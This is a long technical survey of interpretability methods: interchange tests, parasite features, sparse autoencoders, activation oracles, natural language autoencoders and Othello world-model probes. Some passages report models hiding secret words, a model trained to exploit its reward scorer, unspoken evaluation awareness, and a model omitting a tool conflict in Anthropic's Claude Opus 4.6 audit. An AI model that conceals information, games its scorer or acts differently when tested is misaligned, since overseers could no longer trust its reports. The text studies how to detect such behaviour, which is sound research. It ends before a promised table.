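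The language-model experiment used the two-name task from the GPT-2 small studies. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Of the four Pythia models tested, with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learn this task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to randomly initialised versions of all four with 100% interchange accuracy. Since these untrained models can't do the task at all, the maps must have supplied the mechanism, and the result extends to a case that the theorem's fifth assumption excludes.

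In the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

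A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let A, B and C stand for whether the first, second and third pairs of objects match. The expressions "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps. The researchers trained some networks to follow the first procedure and others to follow the second. They then tested both procedures on each network, in the layer where they had trained the intermediate steps. With linear maps, the true procedure scored almost perfectly, while the rival scored about 75% in networks trained on the first procedure and 65% in those trained on the second. With nonlinear maps, the true procedure and its rival scored almost the same.

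Méloux and colleagues had already shown that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network. A high score therefore makes an algorithm only a candidate, and a researcher who tests just one can't tell whether other algorithms would have scored as well.

A low score can also mislead. One deliberately odd algorithm for the two-pairs task, which stores a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map matched over 99% of them, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. In a run on the smallest Pythia model, the map's loss stalled for about 2,000 steps before suddenly falling. Stopping during the stall would have led the researchers to report that the algorithm didn't match.

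### Parasite features

Even linear maps, which can't act as unlimited lookup tables, can make a false hypothesis pass an intervention test. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's input side, which determines when it is on, from its output side, which determines what it does. A parasite feature joins the input side of one feature to the output side of an unrelated one.

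The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Suppose a model stores the subject's gender as −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and no later layer reads this value. It stores grammatical number as −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and this value decides the verb. Both words are singular, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). A researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Her search settles on the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, and she swaps "woman" into "man" along it:

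h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v = (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The number value is now +1, so the model writes "are". The reverse swap gives (2, −1) + (−2, −2) = (0, −3), which is still singular. Every swap between the two words therefore produces the verb that the hypothesis predicts, even though gender never determines number in this model. If she had copied only the gender value, the result would have been (2, −1) and the verb would have stayed singular.

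Checking that edited activations stay within their natural range may not catch this. If a genderless plural such as "keys" ordinarily produces (0, 1), the edited activation is within that range. Parasite features also differ from dormant pathways, which are inactive in ordinary runs, whereas the model in the example uses its number direction in every sentence.

A general linear map makes the problem worse because it can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

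h′ = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b)) w

With a rotation, the direction r that separates the two groups of inputs must be the same as the direction w that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever r separates the groups cleanly enough, even if w is at right angles to r.

They proved a similar result for rotations, but with stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups. If the gender values in the example were only −0.4 and +0.4, the same diagonal swap would raise the number value from −1 to −0.6, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map could enlarge the shift until the verb changed.

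### Gender that controls verbs, and a carry worth seven

To see whether this is possible in real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These rotate the whole activation, apply a further linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and then swap one of the two. They trained these maps on pairs such as "The man next to the counter", followed by "is", and "The woman next to the counter", followed by "are".

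The maps let gender steer the verb in Pythia-1b, and the effect held on new sentence pairs. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, another open model, swaps multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for plain rotations. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well, at roughly 12. Restricting the search to rotations is therefore not a reliable defence. (For genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b, the figure was about 74.)

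The gender hypothesis is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose it and an ordinary run refutes it. A plausible hypothesis that predicts the right answers is more likely to mislead. For example, a person adding 27 and 64 carries one to the tens because the ones digits sum to 11, but carries nothing when adding 18 and 11. If a model also stores the carry as a variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

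Llama 3.1 8B answers 99.1% of such problems correctly. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the interchange test.

The researchers then ran the same search for a carry that changes the answer by some other amount. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so a search that turned 91 into 84 would have to be relying on something else. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps produced the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. The success with 10 therefore provides almost no evidence, because the search would have succeeded with nearly any effect.

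The geometry supports the same conclusion. The researchers moved activations to points across the plane of the two adjusted coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, unedited singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model prefers the matching verb. For addition, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. All the unedited sums lay in the region where the answer stayed the same.

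Deleting both coordinates lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% (±0.13) for random pairs of directions. Later layers may have compensated for the deletion, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model ignores those coordinates. The experiments also don't show that Llama lacks a carry variable, since it may store one in a nonlinear form.

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak point, because they offer conditions that should suffice for independence but don't fully define it. Independence is hard to dispute for gender and verb number. A carry and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so in that example the case for a parasite feature rests mainly on the false amounts and the geometry.

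### Controls against a false match

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Pythia-70m that seems to carry the subject's number to the verb. Her first safeguard is to restrict the map and justify the restriction before she sees the scores. Researchers usually justify linear maps, like linear probes, on the grounds that later layers can probably read what a linear function can decode. Restricting the map also limits how much of the algorithm it can perform by itself.

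The researcher should then repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model and on hypotheses that she knows to be false, with the same kind of map, the same amount of data and the same training time. A high score on the untrained copy means that the map can produce the score without anything the model learned. The untrained copy may not reveal a parasite feature, which depends on a direction that the trained model uses, so testing a false hypothesis on the trained model is a better check for that problem.

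False hypotheses are easiest to interpret when they change only one side of the claim, either the input or the output. The example of a carry worth 7 changes only the output. For the subject's number, the researcher could keep the output, the choice between "is" and "are", and search for a representation that controls this choice and tracks whether the subject is a living thing. She should balance her sentences so that living and non-living subjects are plural equally often. If this search does as well as the one for number, her original score is little evidence of how the model chooses the verb.

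She can also test the input and output sides separately. On the input side, she checks whether singular and plural subjects differ along the direction the map reads from. On the output side, she finds the direction that changes the verb and checks whether the same subjects differ along it in unedited runs. In the invented example, "man" and "woman" both have a number value of −1, so they don't differ along the direction that controls the verb, and the supposed link between gender and verb fails. A real number feature should pass both checks. She can then ablate the direction to test whether ordinary agreement depends on it.

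Testing on new inputs is another good check. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the random version of the 410-million-parameter model, where it had previously matched perfectly. This suggests that the map had memorised how to handle particular names. On the fully trained version, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

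However, parasite features can pass this test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B that let the topic of a review, entertainment or food, control whether the model called it positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swaps between topics still multiplied the odds of the predicted label by 37. Testing on new words exposes a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that exploits two real directions in the model.

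*Causality is key for interpretability claims to generalise*, a 2026 position paper, argues that an intervention supports a claim about how an edit changes a measured behaviour over a set of prompts, and that stronger claims need further assumptions or data.

### What a restricted map can miss

A restricted map may miss features that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so a method that looks for a separate direction for each position will fail. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored nonlinearly, although some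 features needed more than one dimension.

The experiments with "(A and B) or (B and C)" show how hard it can be to tell a hidden feature from a false match. In networks that had learned the task without being pushed towards either procedure, linear maps in the last two layers matched "(A and B) or (B and C)" increasingly well as training went on, then less well. Nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly throughout. The networks may have moved the intermediate steps into a form that only nonlinear maps could read. But nonlinear maps also scored above 80% on many untrained networks, so their success can't confirm this.

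Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend choosing maps case by case, using linear ones when there is reason to expect linear features and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. A researcher can start with rotations and try more flexible maps only if those fail, rerunning the tests with the false hypotheses and the untrained copy at each step. The gap between the real hypothesis's score and the false ones' scores is more informative than the real hypothesis's score alone. If every map flexible enough to find the feature also finds the false ones, interchange accuracy isn't enough to determine whether the network uses the feature.

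## Checking features and descriptions that were found without labels

A researcher who trains a probe starts with a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and labelled examples of it. Other tools turn unlabelled activations into a set of components or a few sentences of English. The researcher then has to find out what each component or sentence tracks, without labels to check her answer against. She also forms her hypothesis by looking at examples, so those examples can't serve as evidence for it.

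### How sparse autoencoders find components

Solinsky and Pakhomov found the number components in Pythia-70m with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The method assumes that a network encodes far more properties than its activations have dimensions, but that only a few of them are present in any one activation. An SAE converts an activation x into a long list of component strengths, z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

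z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the constants b, the function f keeps most strengths at zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one component. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, which favours using few components, and λ sets the balance between the two.

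This objective can favour components that don't match the network's own variables, because no part of it depends on what the components mean. Suppose a network stores "plural" along (1, 0) and "person" along (0, 1), so the activation for "children" is (1, 1). Two components of length 1, one for each property, rebuild it with strengths of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. One diagonal component of length 1 rebuilds it equally well with a strength of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. If the training text contains enough plural nouns for people, the SAE may learn a component for them even though the network stores the two properties separately.

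To name a component, a person or a language model looks at the passages where the component is most active and writes down what they have in common. Another language model then uses this label to predict where the component is active in other text, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that this score can't distinguish a label for what the component does from a label for something correlated with it. If the strongest passages contain "children", "women" and "people", both "plural nouns" and "words for people" fit. Looking only at the strongest passages also misses weaker activity, such as a low but regular response to "keys".

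### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They built activations with 100 dimensions out of 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs of exactly the right size. They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active components per activation, recovered 43%. TopK also recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common, a case in which a closely related design recovered 3 out of 3,200. So the failure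 is not universal, but the reconstruction score gives no warning of it.

In a real language model, where the true directions are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stayed random. They froze the encoder, froze the decoder, or kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
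|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (how well labels predict activity) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing for known concepts with a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the components. A partly random SAE still learns a good deal. Even with a frozen decoder, training can adjust when each component is active, so the component's label may be accurate. The third baseline also restricts training less than it seems to. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

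Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, labels predicted the components' activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. As with probes, random layers preserve much of the input, so an SAE can still find components for individual words.

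In the same study, Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE that finds word components in a random network may be describing that network correctly. They also found that components became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random copies. Earlier work that they cite found clearer differences between trained and random networks, for chess games and for one-layer language models.

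A stronger reply is that an average over many components doesn't show whether a particular one is sound, and a researcher can test that one by intervening. Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known case in which researchers studied Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A "Texas" component was active while the model worked out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced it with a "California" component, the model answered "Sacramento". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool, and they are valuable if researchers treat each component as a suggestion to test. An accurate label doesn't guarantee that a component affects the output, since Munigety found features in GPT-2 that were selective but only partly causal.

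### Asking a model about activations

SAE components still need names. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, avoided that step by training language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompt to such an oracle contains a question and a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

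h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learns from about a million examples with known answers. These examples include questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations.

The main test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from such models. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on harmful advice. It identified the subject of that training, such as risky finance, about as well as existing methods.

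However, the wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

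### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

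L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately from its text.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% after full training. Shuffling the points of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had probably not developed a hidden code.

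### Invented claims

The descriptions contain many false details. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a text says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included three wrong names.

Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into single claims and compare each with the source text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. The unsupported claims could include reasonable guesses about what comes next, so this isn't the rate of false claims. The descriptions were still informative, since a model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99%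 of the time.

More training doesn't reduce false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 against the source texts and found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. They also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference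 was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

These rules of thumb come from claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, because there are no known correct answers to check those claims against. Recurrence is weaker evidence than repeated independent observations would be, because neighbouring activations resemble each other and pass through the same verbalizer, which can repeat the same mistake.

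Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If all activations have length 1 and μ is the average of those that fit a description, the lowest possible error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2 and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the information. Flow-NLA instead rewards a description for helping to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, where ruling out "up" and "down" does help. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

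### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the auditors to suspect that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They later found such examples.

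In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. A separate analysis using SAE components supported this account. In both cases, independent evidence supported a hypothesis that came from the NLA.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate rose when they steered the model towards awareness of evaluation and tended to fall when they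 made the prompts more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. This is again a problem of confounders, and a contrast set could help. It could include, for example, an exam question that a student pastes into a chat, which looks like a benchmark but isn't a test of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to steer a model. While the model was writing a couplet about a hungry rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. The result links the edited part of the description to something that can affect the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate.

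### The activation or the describer's own knowledge

A verbalizer is itself a language model with extensive knowledge of its own. If it recovers "United States" from an activation, it can add "dollar" even if the model under study had not retrieved the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two earlier methods have this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One of those methods, LIT, is the direct forerunner of activation oracles.

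The researchers first gave the describing model the original text and the question, with no activation. On six kinds of factual question, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly this way. With activations, LIT also scored 64%, and the other method, Patchscopes, scored 38%. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and passed this reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This approach did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. Success on such questions therefore shows only that the activation preserves the input. Finally, they used a describing model that had learned facts the target model had not, and its answers often came from its own knowledge.

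Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an automated auditor on a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Using an NLA, the auditor discovered this without access to the training data. But the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the trained model, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights.

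Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by applying NLAs built for ordinary models to versions of those models that were later trained to conceal a secret word. Given the difference between the two models' activations, the NLAs produced the secret word for most of these versions, although they had been built without any information about which word each version concealed.

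They also tested the verbalizers on sums of activations, such as "king" − "man" + "woman". The descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the verbalizer never named the expected word when given only the third word's activation ("woman"), it still named it in 77–82% of descriptions of the sum. No input text produced these sums, so the verbalizer must have been responding to the activation itself.

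### When an oracle leaves something out

A description can also omit what the activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf" than oracles trained on other models. When the models had been trained only on the word game and were willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the concealed word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

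A linear probe on the oracle's late activations identified the concealed word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. The probability of the right word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. They suggest that the oracle learns not to report a word that is present throughout training. The experiment covers one base model and five words, but it is enough to show that an oracle's failure to report something is poor evidence that the information is absent.

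The choice of layer can have the same effect. In the audit of the secretly trained model, descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle mentioned flaws in the scoring system, but descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

### What a good reconstruction leaves unproved

Several papers from autumn 2026 criticise the use of reconstruction as a measure of quality. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Let σ be any reversible rewriting of texts, such as one that swaps "singular" and "plural" everywhere. If the verbalizer's output passes through σ and the reconstructor first undoes it, then

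(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The reconstruction is identical, but anyone who reads the description now gets the number wrong. Starting an NLA from English summaries makes such an extreme case unlikely, and the proof doesn't show how often real NLAs mislead. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. Yet judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

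Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn. For each of about 95 conversations per model, he had a language model write a short true account and up to eight false ones that differed in one or two claims. Another model then had to pick out the true account. The false accounts can give themselves away by their wording, so he repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and used that score as a floor:

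gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the score was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain was 26% for Gemma-3-12B and nearly 100% for a reader given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. The test is harsh because it depends on details and uses a single description from a single token. Anthropic recommends reading many descriptions for common themes.

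In another experiment, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint. Whether the hint caused the answer can't be determined from the conversation, so he ran the same questions without it to find out. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Šekrst and Geld give a related example, a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second, which is the one an auditor cares about, could be false with little or no effect on the reconstruction. They add that researchers can usually verify such claims for ordinary behaviour, but not for hidden aims or deception, which auditors most want to find. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language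 Autoencoders* (2026), is nevertheless subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

### Checks for a proposed label

Suppose a language model has labelled a component of an SAE for Pythia-70m "plural subject". Or suppose a verbalizer, given the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet", writes that there is a plural subject whose verb has not yet appeared. In either case, the researcher should first turn the label or description into a testable claim and list the rival explanations.

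She should collect new sentences at every level of the component's activity, including zero. She should then measure how often the subject is plural when the component is active, and how often the component is active when the subject is plural. The label "plural subject" would do well on the first measure and badly on the second if the component responded only to plural subjects that refer to people. Contrast sentences can then test rival explanations, such as that the component tracks the number of the nearest noun. She should also run the same labelling procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If it produces equally good labels there, the label's score is no evidence that the model learned the feature.

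A pair of closely matched inputs tests a description better than a general impression does. Lek and colleagues use "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", then give a reader only the description and ask who lent the book. Here the researcher would sample several descriptions of the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet" and in "The key near the cabinet", and compare them. If the grammatical number in the descriptions doesn't change with the subject, the claim fails. If it does, she still needs to check how much of the description a language model could write from the text alone, without the activation. To rule out the describer's own knowledge as the source, she can use a fact that only the model under study has learned, as in the secret-word experiments.

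The next step is to write down the expected change in the verb and then intervene, using a random direction of the same size as a control. If the label came from a verbalizer, an edited description can supply the steering direction.

If the tool reports nothing about plural subjects, the researcher should test whether it can report them at all, using sentences where a probe has found the subject's number in the activation. She should also try other layers and, if the tool is an oracle, another oracle trained on a different version of the model. If she can neither construct a known case nor predict the effect of an intervention, as may happen with a claim about a model's hidden aims, the label remains a hypothesis however often the tool produces it.

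## A full verification: the board inside a network that plays Othello

Board games are useful for testing these methods because a simple program can work out the true state of the board after every move. In the best-known case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network only on lists of Othello moves and found evidence that it tracked the board (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Other researchers have since corrected, repeated and disputed parts of this result.

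### The game and the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place each new disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. For example, if D4 is black and E4 is white, black can play F4 and turn the disc on E4 black. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

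Li and colleagues used a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learns which moves are legal rather than which are good. Each game appears as a list such as "F5 D6 C3", with no mention of a board, colours or rules.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it did almost as well (0.02%). Memorising games therefore can't explain the network's accuracy, but these results don't show that it tracks the board.

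The table states the claim in its current form.

| Part of the claim | The board in the Othello network |
|---|---|
| State | The activation's position along three directions for each square (192 in all) |
| Layer and position | Middle and later layers, at the latest move |
| Feature | Whether the square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc |
| Inputs | Games of random legal moves |
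| Task | Predicting legal next moves |
| Rivals | The list of moves; who placed each disc; the set of legal next moves |

### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues originally labelled each square black, white or empty. In the best layer, a nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained copy of the network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the possibility that the activations contain only the list of moves and the probe computes the board from it. The difference in error rates makes this less likely.

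Linear probes did much worse. Their error never fell below 20.4% on the trained network, compared with 26.7% on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares in the best layer with these labels, compared with only about 75% with black and white.

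Some simple algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is then

c = m × s

If the network stores m and s along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't multiply them to get a disc's colour. It can still detect empty squares. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and every disc's colour at chance would be right about 75% of the time, which is roughly what Nanda and colleagues found. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, so it succeeded with the original labels.

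A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the network has the feature and stores it in a simple way. Black and white are natural labels for someone watching the game, but the rules are the same for both players, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of black and white an example of "projecting our preconceptions".

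A researcher who tries enough labels may find some that work by chance, so new labels need independent support. Nanda and colleagues found this support in attention heads that attend only to the player's own moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reached the same labels and found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer network. The best labels also depend on the task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku organises its activations by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, instead of by single cells.

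The untrained-network control is weaker for the new labels. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was right on only 34–37% of squares. But guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, and a well-trained probe should come close to that even on uninformative activations, so the reported figure probably understates what a probe can read from an untrained network.

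The 192 directions may also have a simpler structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels, and scores a combination as

score(square, label) = rᵀ B f

where B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activation. This probe matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to squares that are adjacent on the board, well above the share for probes trained on random codes. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores squares and labels separately.

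### The definition of a learned world model

Researchers often describe the Othello result by saying that the network has a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the term a formal definition. Let w be the state of the world (here, a game in progress), α(w) the data that the network receives (the list of moves), and f₁ the part of the network before the activation under study. The activation contains a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers a simplified description φ(w) of the world:

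g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For Othello, φ(w) is the board. Because this condition is easy to meet trivially, they add several others:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it predicts some aspect of the output, including when a researcher changes the activation.
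- It is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output.

The Othello board meets the first condition only in part. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, because an occupied square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" is nearly opposite to the signal that the first attention layer uses to mark a square as played (an average cosine similarity of −0.86). The list also shows who placed each disc, but it is harder to track which discs have changed colour since. A separate linear probe identified the discs that the latest move had flipped with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97%, so the network does represent these changes.

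The board is emergent because different boards can allow the same legal moves, so the network's output doesn't determine the board. The last two conditions require interventions.

### Flipping a disc inside the network

Suppose the activation represents the disc on E4 as "yours". If the network uses this information, changing it to "mine" should make the network predict the moves that would be legal if the disc belonged to the player to move.

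Li and colleagues adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe output the new value. Nanda and colleagues used steering, adding the linear probe's direction for the new label to the activation.

Both groups edited several layers at the latest move, because later layers can otherwise restore the original value. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer undid an edit that had flipped a disc.

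If the edited board has N legal moves, the researchers take the network's N most probable moves. They count each illegal move among them, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. The table shows the average number of errors.
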